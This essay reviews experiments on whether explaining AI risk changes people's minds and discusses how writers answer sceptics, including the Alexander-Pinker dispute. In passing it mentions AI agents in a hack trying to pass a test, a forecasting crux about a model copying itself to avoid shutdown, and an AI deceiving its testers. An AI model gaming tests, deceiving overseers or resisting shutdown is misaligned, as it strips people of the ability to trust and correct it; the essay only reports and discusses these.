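The polls of autumn 2026 can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the Hugging Face hack or an election campaign, but an experiment can if it randomly assigns people to read either the argument or something else. A few people have run such experiments on AI risk, and more have run weaker tests with no comparison group. Most found that a clear explanation makes the average reader somewhat more worried. Committed sceptics are a harder case, and few of the tests included many of them.

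### Half a point on a ten-point scale

In 2016 Scott Alexander asked his blog's readers to read an essay and then say how worried they were about AI. The last digit of each reader's birth date decided which of five essays they read. Four made the case for AI risk: Tim Urban's introduction from Wait But Why, a draft FAQ by Alexander, and pieces by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation, and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10 per cent of readers felt fairly sure who had written theirs.

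According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, average concern rose by 0.5 points on a scale of 1 to 10. People who read one of four essays about AI were significantly more concerned than people who read a placebo essay, but the four essays did not differ significantly in their effect. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and readers of every AI essay were still more concerned than the placebo group.

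Alexander's essay answered newcomers' common questions and objections, so the experiment also happened to test whether addressing misconceptions directly changes minds. His essay did no better or worse than the others. But the essays also differed in length and tone (one reader found Cantor's patronising), and Cantor had tried to answer common objections too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answering objections.

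On the narrower questions, these readers were most doubtful that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a single year. They rated the likelihood at 4.8 out of 10 on average before reading the essays and 5.2 afterwards. Their average rating for a superintelligent AI turning hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8. For human-level AI becoming superintelligent within 30 years, it stayed at 7.3.

Those starting scores are high because the participants were not typical members of the public. Only about 2 per cent had never heard of the debate, and 60 per cent knew it fairly well. The remaining 38 per cent, who knew a little, became 0.8 points more concerned, which Alexander did not consider clearly different from 0.5. The participants also liked his writing enough to read his blog. One commenter suspected that some were just being polite to an author who was plainly trying to convince them,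 and wondered whether someone "less beloved" than Alexander would get the same result. To check whether people were simply raising an earlier score, Alexander had given only half of them a questionnaire beforehand. Both halves changed in the same way, but people in either half could still have been polite. The result a month later is better evidence because politeness should fade, although many participants would still have remembered which essay they had read.

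The follow-up had a different weakness, which was that only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second. The missing 1,280 can't explain the original rise, which Alexander measured on a single day, but they matter for how long it lasted. If the people who stayed kept a gain of 0.3 points while those who left went back to their old views, the average lasting gain was about 0.2. One commenter suggested that some people may have left because the subject repelled them. If the essays had made everyone who left half a point *less* concerned than before, the average gain would be almost zero. Nothing suggests that it was that bad, and people abandon surveys for many unrelated reasons. But with a 35 per cent drop-out rate, the follow-up could have missed some readers whom the essays put off.

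### The newer tests

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a later experiment on 1,200 Americans who were not followers of a particular blog. Johanna ran it for a master's dissertation at Oxford, with some funding from Lightspeed Grants. She randomly assigned participants to a control group or to read an article on AI risk that was fearful, hopeful or a mixture of the two. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. On a scale of 1 to 7, 9 per cent of its readers chose 7, "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1, "extremely low".

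People who rate the risk as extremely low are about the closest these samples come to sceptics, so the second result should encourage advocates. All three articles also increased support for a federal regulator, with no significant difference between them, although readers found the fearful one less credible. But Johanna questioned people straight after they read the articles and used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences. These results fit those of Hoes and Gilardi, whose catastrophic headlines also raised people's estimates of what AI could do.

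The other recent tests have no control group. In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised several counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may be better at interpreting human values. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event when asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

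Between the two surveys, 61 per cent of people kept the same answer, and the mean rose by only 6 points. The median rose more, from about 50 to about 70 per cent, because people chose between seven broad ranges and the median could move only in whole ranges. Newcomers changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower estimate and none gave a higher one.

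This audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and its median member already thought catastrophe was as likely as not. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. Kestin and Soares treat the audience's increased confidence as further evidence that people had really changed their beliefs. It probably is, but a misleading talk could increase confidence just as much, so the increase isn't evidence that the new beliefs were more accurate.

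Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, recruited 100 Americans for a pilot study. Twenty were friends and relatives, and recruiting the other 80 cost him $125.71. Each person read one of four texts for about three minutes and then said whether it had changed their mind. 79 per cent said they had become more concerned. Asking people directly whether they changed their mind is likely to encourage them to say yes. Alexander instead asked people for a rating and calculated the change himself.

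The four texts covered expert opinion, instrumental convergence, an analogy for superintelligence and a story about gradual loss of control. The story scored highest and instrumental convergence lowest, but the differences were not statistically significant. Wilson reports an effect size of 0.228 and interprets this as a moderate impact of the reading on concern. But the figure comes from comparing the texts, so it measures how much their scores differed rather than how much reading them changed anyone's concern.

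**Chatbots.** Mikhail, a LessWrong user, helped build a chatbot that asks people why they think AI probably won't kill everyone, then responds to their reasons. He judged about a third of its replies "basically perfect". He was still looking for funding when he announced it, and no controlled test supported his impression that it worked. One visitor told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded instead of six, and that this was still a very dumb idea. The chatbot kept arguing that all six were loaded, although the difference hardly mattered because he already agreed that people should stop.

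A commenter suggested testing the chatbot the way researchers had tested news articles and videos, by asking people before and afterwards to list the three most likely causes of human extinction. Anyone who added AI, or moved it up the list, would count as converted. Conversion rates in the commenter's own research were typically between 30 and 65 per cent. But people who have just watched a video about AI causing extinction will naturally think of AI when asked this question, even if the video didn't convince them. This makes it hard to tell a changed belief from a fresh memory in studies that ask the same people the same questions before and after, such as *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication*, which tested articles and videos on American and Dutch participants. A follow-up, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, added a rating of concern from 0 to 10,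 which is a better measure, but it still had no comparison group.

Most people who run these tests hope the message works, and they are less likely to write a blog post about a disappointing result. One exception is *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024), which describes a casual survey about arguments for AI risk. Grace found the results very confusing.

### Which messages do campaigners prefer?

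The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand AI regulation, worked with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations to test 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes how each participant saw four messages at a time, over 15 rounds, and picked the most and least compelling in each round. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

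Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public. Their ranking can't establish this, because one theme has to come last whether all 18 messages would lead some people to sign a petition or none would. They also argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction. Johanna's results count against this, since her fearful article made people rate the risk higher. But a message can change what people believe without being the one they act on. Far more Americans worry about AI when a pollster asks than name it as the country's top problem, as one would expect if it is easier to convince people of existential risk than to campaign on it.

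The opinion research firm Engagious ran dial tests in the summer of 2026, as news of the Hugging Face hack came out. In these tests, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in late July and mid-August, but does not name a client or give the number of participants. The first round's script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second round's script replaced the executives with a plain account of the hack, which most participants had not heard of. This account had "a sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer dismissed future risks as fearmongering.

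This is useful evidence about sceptics, whom appeals to authority fail to convince, but it is not strong. Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The new version prompted participants to mention *Terminator*, *2001* and *Star Trek*, so they may have become more worried without picturing the danger any more accurately. In the first round, participants had supported six specific policies, such as requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wants those policies may not need to convince anyone about extinction.

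### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project that gave its participants a better chance to persuade each other than any essay gets. The institute, which had also run the 2022 tournament between experts and superforecasters, recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 concerned participants were experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

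The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that sceptics and concerned participants hardly converged. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The concerned group's median was therefore still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times. Many participants said that the arguments they heard during the project were not what changed their views.

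Wilson became convinced through his own conversations that scepticism reflects a lack of understanding of the risks, and Field found some support for this. Among the AI professionals he surveyed, 29 per cent of those more familiar with instrumental convergence believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. But the correlation between knowing the concept and calling catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

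Misunderstanding explains even less about the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, since they and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the concerned group began its own summary by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' summary of that group's case left this out. The omission matters because advocates have to describe how a catastrophe would happen if survival is the normal outcome, but sceptics have to explain why everything will go right if survival depends on it.

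The two groups also agreed more than one might expect. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Severe harm could mean extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The groups disagreed mainly about speed. The concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would often develop lethal goals, thought that killing everyone would remain difficult, and expected society to respond to danger.

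These differences came from two starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when humans reached new continents and the large mammals there died out. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

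Readers drew different lessons from that. One suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because there are no past cases to cite. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that a long argument about the future probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. Both points seem right. That the sceptics weren't persuaded is a reason for advocates to lower their confidence, which the concerned group did slightly, but it doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.12 per cent.

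Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, but a striking finding could have a larger effect. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent sees a 5 per cent chance of such a finding, and would move to 1 per cent if it came. The finding would make their estimate about eight times higher, but because they think it unlikely, it has little effect on the change they expect today.

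According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics who gave these answers typically did not find the theory persuasive, but would change their views in response to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The conservatives in Engagious's groups reacted in much the same way to the Hugging Face story. That hack doesn't match the METR question, because OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive. Still, an essay for sceptics in late 2026 can cite events that were only hypothetical when these forecasters answered.

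### Do corrections backfire?

People who fear damage to the debate sometimes cite the backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief makes it stronger. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported it in 2010. They gave students a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, and added a correction to some copies. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe Iraq had had the weapons than those who didn't.

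Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people. Many of the issues were highly partisan, but none of the corrections backfired. Nyhan has since accepted that corrections usually make people's beliefs somewhat more accurate, although the improvement often fades or is undone by what politicians and the media continue to say. In a joint study, the four researchers also found that Donald Trump's supporters accepted corrections of his claims without thinking less of him. A sceptic might likewise accept that the coffee robot needs no survival instinct and still be no more worried about AI than before.

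So people needn't avoid correcting a misconception for fear of strengthening it, but a correction may not remove it completely. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reviews this research in the journal *Information*. In the experiments it describes, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They remembered the correction when asked about it directly, but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. This is compatible with what Wood and Porter found, since people can answer a factual question correctly and still reason from the misconception. Someone may agree that AI needn't hate people to be dangerous, and still picture the Terminator when thinking about the risk.

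Baum therefore expects preventing misinformation about superintelligence to be more valuable than correcting it afterwards. His most straightforward suggestion is to educate prominent people before they speak, so that they pass on accurate information. He admits that his ideas about prevention are more speculative than those about correction, because researchers have mostly studied correction, which is easier to test in a laboratory.

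His clearest example of a false statement comes from Steven Pinker, who wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many domains). A survey had counted 45 such projects, one of them at Pinker's own university. A short conversation beforehand could have prevented the error. By late 2026, most prominent critics have been stating their views for years, so prevention is no longer possible with them. It could still work with people hearing about the subject for the first time, the group whose views changed most at Harvard.

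Baum's definition of misinformation is too broad to guide correction, because it includes claims that are still in dispute but will later turn out to be false. One of his examples is whether an AI would learn to deceive its testers before they noticed that it was dangerous. Bostrom thinks it could, while Goertzel expects the testers to notice the danger first. One of them must be wrong about any given system, so by Baum's definition one of them is spreading misinformation. But nobody yet knows which, and Baum takes no position. A campaign to "correct" Goertzel would therefore only promote one side of an unresolved dispute. Prevention and correction make sense only for errors like Pinker's, which anyone could have checked by counting the projects.

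### Warning people in advance

One way to protect people from misinformation is inoculation, which means explaining what is wrong with a misleading argument before they encounter it. In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this on about 2,000 Americans, using climate change as the topic. Telling people that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimates of the consensus considerably, but also showing them a misleading petition cancelled the gain. A brief warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about two-thirds. Writers on AI risk can use the same method, but they have no comparable consensus to cite.

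The nearest recent test involves persuasion *by* AI. In the studies behind *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a chatbot tried to change participants' opinions over at least three exchanges, and only some participants saw a general warning first. As the title indicates, the warning helped people resist.

But resistance is only good if the claim people resist is false. A warning about persuasive chatbots could help someone reject propaganda, but it could equally lead a sceptic to reject a sound argument about AI risk. Explaining exactly what is wrong with an argument at least gives the audience something to check, whereas warning them about the person making it comes close to dismissing the argument without answering it.

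### Facts, and how many of them

Conspiracy theorists have a reputation for ignoring evidence, so they are a hard test of whether explanation works. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reviews earlier work in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and an AI model answered their specific reasons with evidence. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. The paper adds that this also happens when people think they are talking to a human, so the AI's apparent neutrality can't fully explain the effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed their debate opponent was an AI did move further towards its position. But this was a correlation, and they may have decided their opponent was an AI because they had agreed with it.

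*Just the Facts* (2026) tested which features of the AI conversation reduce belief in a conspiracy theory by removing them one at a time. When the AI had no instruction to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale. When participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably different from the fall in the standard conversation. Replies of about half the usual length also worked about as well. The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. People who tell a sceptic openly that they hope to convince them may therefore lose very little persuasiveness.

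The effect may not extend to new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI reduced belief in the false claims discussed, but left people no better at judging other claims on their own. An essay that debunks the killer-robot myth probably won't help readers recognise other myths about AI.

The largest study of this kind, by Britain's AI Security Institute and several universities, tested how well 19 AI models could change political opinions. It involved more than 76,000 people, over 700 issues and a control group. The institute's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, and no other strategy, including storytelling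 and moral appeals, helped as much. For example, if the basic instruction moved opinion by 8 points, the factual one would move it by about 10.

But the same techniques made the models less accurate. AISI does not think false claims are more convincing than true ones. One possible explanation is that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of reliable ones. The same could happen to a human writer who keeps adding examples to an essay. This loss of accuracy is also a reason to be careful with Mikhail's chatbot. He says his team worked hard to make its arguments valid, and he refused to publish its instructions because other people could use them dishonestly. But without a check on its accuracy, nobody else can tell whether it convinces people because its arguments are right.

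These results apply better to misconceptions than to disagreements. Somebody who believes a secret group staged an event is wrong about the past, and records can show it. Somebody who believes AI agents can't work towards a goal over many steps is also wrong about a fact, and a few good examples might well change their mind. But most of the root disagreements Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews were about forecasts and causes, where the decisive facts don't exist yet. That may be why one conversation with a chatbot can shift a conspiracy theorist's views, while eight weeks of argument barely changed the superforecasters' views.

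### What about everyone else?

All these studies of AI risk messages measured effects only on the people who read, heard or discussed the argument, not on onlookers or the discussion that followed. The follow-up to Alexander's experiment comes closest to a test for lasting harm. It found that readers remained more concerned a month later, though a third had dropped out. In Johanna's study, readers of the fearful and hopeful articles reported somewhat stronger intentions than the control group to start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Nobody checked whether those conversations took place or how much of the argument they conveyed. Jagiello and Hills did follow messages from person to person, but those messages were about nuclear energy or food additives.

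The experiments with AI models can't fill this gap, because those conversations were private and participants could change their minds without losing face. A critic who answers a published essay does so in front of colleagues and followers. Onlookers' views may also matter to the people arguing. For both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

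The comments under Alexander's results give a little evidence of what onlookers think. The first commenter, who had missed the survey, found the experiment "vaguely unsettling" and worried that the people warning about AI were giving up on convincing others and starting to manipulate them instead.

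## Should a writer answer sceptics' misconceptions directly, and if so how?

Explaining AI risk tends to make the average reader a little more worried, but that doesn't settle whether a writer should name a misconception and answer it, or explain the risk correctly without mentioning it. There are good reasons to answer. A reader stuck on an objection may not take in what follows, onlookers often share the objection, and a false claim that nobody challenges gets repeated. But in answering misconceptions, people writing about AI risk have also guessed wrongly what readers believe, mistaken considered disagreement for ignorance, picked on the weakest critics, and started fights.

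### "But why do you think that?"

Lyle Cantor's essay, one of those used in Scott Alexander's 2016 experiment, introduced the paperclip maximizer and then raised an objection that a reader might have, that such an intelligent machine would surely see that there are better things to make than paperclips. Cantor responded by asking the reader, "But why do you think that?"

Rebecca Friedman stopped reading at that point. She explained in the comments at Slate Star Codex that she didn't think that. She had grown up on science fiction and saw "no earthly reason" for an AI to think like a human, so she felt Cantor was talking down to her.

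Cantor replied that he had expected the vast majority of readers to raise this objection. He considered the orthogonality thesis the main obstacle to persuading people, so after each claim he stated the most common objection and answered it before moving on. He thought the direct question might even have helped readers who did hold the objection. But he agreed that it was rude to tell people what they were thinking, and called it "a habit worth breaking".

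They could both be right, because they had different readers in mind. Suppose Cantor's passage wins over 20 per cent of the readers who hold the objection and drives away 5 per cent of those who don't. If half of 1,000 readers hold it, the passage wins over 100 people and drives away 25. If only a tenth hold it, the passage wins over 20 and drives away 45. The gains and losses are equal when one reader in five holds the objection. Suppose instead that he had written "some people expect the machine to notice", and that this won over just as large a share of those who hold the objection but drove away only 1 per cent of the others. Answering the objection would then be worthwhile even if only one reader in 20 held it.

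The percentages are invented, but the reasoning suggests that a writer who doesn't know the audience should usually answer a common objection without saying whose it is. Cantor had probably misjudged Alexander's readers, most of whom already knew the debate fairly well. His guess might have been much better for newspaper readers.

Alexander's own essay in the experiment was a list of questions and answers, which lets readers skip questions they would never have asked. Several commenters liked it, including one whose friends appreciated its answers to newcomers' concerns and another who was looking forward to sending it to sceptical friends. The essay persuaded people no better than the others did, so the case for this form is that it annoys fewer readers.

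### Correcting a famous critic

The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed the fear of AI in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and people have been correcting him ever since. He has many admirers, including some who worry about AI, so the replies also reach onlookers who trust him.

Accusing a sceptic of dishonesty gives his friends something to discuss other than his errors. *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Steven Pinker of knocking down "unserious or non-existent positions" and ignoring the strongest ones. One reader agreed that Pinker's chapter was extremely bad but wished for "a temperate tight critique" instead. The existential risk scholar Phil Torres then went further in the magazine Salon, urging people to comb the book for errors that Pinker had "perhaps intentionally concealed". *A response from Steve Pinker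 to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, remarked that Torres seemed to "have it in for" the New Atheists, a group of prominent critics of religion.

By then, Freitas-Groff (2018) had published a milder reply, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* He began by sharing Pinker's worry that AI risk could take resources from better causes, then pointed out that this begs the question, since AI deserves those resources if and only if the risk is serious. He also granted that many past predictions had been wrong and that the probability might be small. Unlike Torres's reply, this one does not require Pinker's admirers to decide he is a fraud before they can follow the argument. Nobody measured which reply persuaded more people.

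Factual errors are the easiest misconceptions to answer directly. When Pinker wrote that he knew of nobody trying to build artificial general intelligence, a count of 45 such projects was a complete answer, and leaving the claim uncorrected would have had no benefit.

### Misinformed or unconvinced?

Pinker argued about AI again in 2022, this time with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a discussion of that exchange, commenters were saddened that Pinker had spent years on the subject while showing no familiarity with ideas such as instrumental convergence. One thought he might be someone who "simply hasn't read about" them, and wondered where he would have found a good introduction.

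It was charitable to guess that Pinker hadn't heard of instrumental convergence, and that may once have been true. But the same discussion mentions Stuart Russell's appearance in a podcast debate, and Russell is one of the best people to hear the argument from. After so many exchanges, it seems more likely that Pinker has heard of the concept and doesn't find it convincing. If so, explaining it again won't help much.

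The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* is a clearer case of a critic knowing the correction and rejecting it. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." The essayist quotes this and disagrees, arguing that whether an AI is conscious matters for predicting what it will do, and that much of the book makes sense only if machines become conscious. Replying that the argument doesn't require consciousness would just repeat the point the essayist has already rejected. It would be more useful to point out that people can predict Stockfish's moves quite well without knowing whether it is conscious, and then ask whether that would also be true of a system with much broader abilities.

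Some sceptics hold almost none of the beliefs that a writer might expect. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, interviewed the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan, who puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". Shapira reports in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that Narayanan nevertheless expects AI to start improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human. Narayanan also gives a 5 per cent chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050. He rules out doom for economic reasons, arguing that many AIs will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single system can take control of the future. A writer who explained to him that AI may become very capable would only be repeating what he already believes.

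Writers may also be tempted to answer only the easiest critics. President Trump's claims about marching robots are easy to answer, but Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk given in Zagreb, is harder. It sets out the premises that Nick Bostrom's argument needs, starting with the observation that thinking minds exist, before criticising the argument. It also includes the concession that enough people take the scenario seriously "that we have to take *them* seriously". Technical corrections would not answer Ball, because he thinks the real counter-argument is about framing, not "numbers or probabilities".

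Still, far more people have heard the President than the talk in Zagreb. If the purpose is to help the public, the crude objection may deserve the most space because it is the most common. But it would be a mistake to answer it and then claim that the sceptics have no case.

One safeguard is to pass an Ideological Turing Test, which means restating the critic's view before answering it, well enough that the critic would accept the summary. Alexander seems to have failed this test in his 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who complained in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) of "a gross misrepresentation". Cowen mostly objected that Alexander had ignored his points about China, about uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability, and about AI development happening anyway. Alexander was entitled to concentrate on one argument, but a reader who knew Cowen's position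 only from the reply would have understood it poorly.

Shapira tried the same test on a hostile critic, Steven Balik, after the April attack on Sam Altman's home. Balik blamed Yudkowsky for "calling for bombing", a reference to a 2023 article that mentioned airstrikes. According to the chapter list of *Are AI Doomers "Calling for Violence" Against AI CEOs*, Shapira passed the test after half an hour and the two men found common ground a quarter of an hour later. Balik still called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" at the end, so the common ground was limited.

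### The duel

On 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after Coxon resigned, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He wrote that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against somebody who would push back.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined six days later in Quillette. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs. Pinker had done only one, in which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. He liked the idea of betting but thought bets should be on checkable predictions, not on who sways an audience. He apologised for any offence and called Alexander's integrity inspiring, but stood by the word "preposterous" for most doom scenarios, beginning with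 a paperclip maximizer that uses human bodies as raw material.

Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one because California law didn't allow him to challenge Pinker to a duel. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and wanted to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence. But first he would answer the four arguments in Pinker's letter.

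Pinker's first argument was that people who fear doom treat intelligence as a single quantity, which they extrapolate from animals to humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others. In his view, its knowledge is limited because it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

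Alexander answered that each generation of GPT has been better than the last at practically everything. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' test scores, and studies that found something similar in rats and primates. He also recalled a 2017 spoof paper which argued that machines can never be larger than humans because "large" is ambiguous: a snake is long but not tall. The word is ambiguous when comparing a short, fat person with a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is larger than both.

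The cruise ship example is a good answer to the idea that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Statistics about test scores are weaker support, because people may find it natural to think of intelligence as a single scale. Hanania suggested in an earlier email exchange with Pinker (*Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*) that arguments about IQ had primed people to imagine one scale running through every species and on to machines. Neither the statistics nor the ship example addresses Pinker's point about experiments. Even a brilliant biologist has to wait for cells to grow. How long a superintelligence would have to wait is an open question, and the answer would affect how much time people had to react.

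Pinker's other objections are closer to the old misconceptions. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染"AI 末日"无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of The Decoder's coverage, he argued that the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate and assumes a system that pursues one goal at the expense of everything else. He also argued that doom scenarios don't help with the dangers he takes seriously, which are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He recommended careful safety engineering for those dangers, with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control.

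The writer Hollis Robbins summarised both men's positions in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. In Robbins's account, Alexander believes that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended. That answers the objection about dominance, because a machine with the wrong goal can be dangerous without wanting to rule anybody. It only partly answers the objection about a single goal, because a system with one unintended goal might have many others that restrain it.

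### Did the arguments meet?

Pinker and Alexander disagree directly on some points. By Robbins's account, Pinker considers it a safeguard that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over power to the machines. This is a real disagreement, and a far more interesting one than whether robots would be evil. It is mostly about what people will do, so no explanation of instrumental convergence could settle it.

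Elsewhere, Alexander and Pinker each argued against a view slightly different from the one the other held. Alexander said his argument needed only the claim that AI would at some point exceed human intelligence, so "perfect omniscience" was Pinker's addition. But Alexander also wrote that at each new GPT model Pinker seemed to find further improvement implausible, and as evidence he quoted Pinker's 2023 remark, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." That remark doesn't fully support the accusation, because someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect improvement. Alexander's larger point still holds, because Pinker had repeatedly expected too little of these models.

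Pinker admitted in his letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. Alexander accepted that progress would eventually level off and that present AI is better than people at some things and worse at others. But neither changed his position on whether AI might kill everyone. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) was still treating Alexander's forecasts as science fiction in November, and by Robbins's account he dismissed such probabilities as "moods with decimal points".

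### What did the insults achieve?

Alexander complained that Pinker had said, or helped others say, that men fear AI because they are men, that nobody should trust people with "unconventional lifestyles", and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Pinker denied making personal attacks and said people should not confuse attacking an idea with attacking a person.

Pinker has also criticised how a group of people think, not just one scenario. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces, he wrote that people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruism movements, which he thought had "jumped the shark". Alexander belongs to that group. Even so, the passage is ordinary polemic, and "dishonorable" is a much more serious charge.

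Alexander had once advised against this kind of judgement. In a passage Stafforini collected in *Steven Pinker*, he asked why anyone would worry about whether to "respect" Pinker, whom he thought was best seen as "a black box" that produces arguments for others to evaluate. If half of the arguments were false, he said, people could reject those and move on.

The challenge attracted attention. Many podcasters wrote to Alexander offering to host the debate, and Shapira's episode with the author Robert Wright, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift*, has a chapter called "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?" The challenge may also have drawn a fuller answer from Pinker. Quillette estimates that his first letter takes 8 minutes to read and his November essay 52.

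But much of that attention went to the quarrel. Pinker used "Really? Really?" as the first heading of his November essay. Robbins awarded points, and complained that the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man" with little idea what they disagree about. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*, Alexander said he didn't feel that they had made progress, though he said this might be his bias. He wasn't sure whether silence would now count as conceding, or whether replying would only oblige Pinker to write another 10,000 words.

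A politer letter might not have changed Pinker's mind either, since eight weeks of courteous argument hardly moved the superforecasters. The rudeness probably did its harm among onlookers. Someone who read only Pinker's September letter and the start of Alexander's reply would have seen Pinker apologise and Alexander say he wanted to watch him "squirm". That reader could easily prefer Pinker without considering any argument about AI.

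### How much should a writer hedge?

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, without a "probably". After it came out, people who shared their fear disputed whether hedging by their own side had ended the book's momentum. This is plausible, because if every sympathetic reviewer starts by explaining where the book goes too far, an undecided reader may conclude that even its supporters don't believe its main claim.

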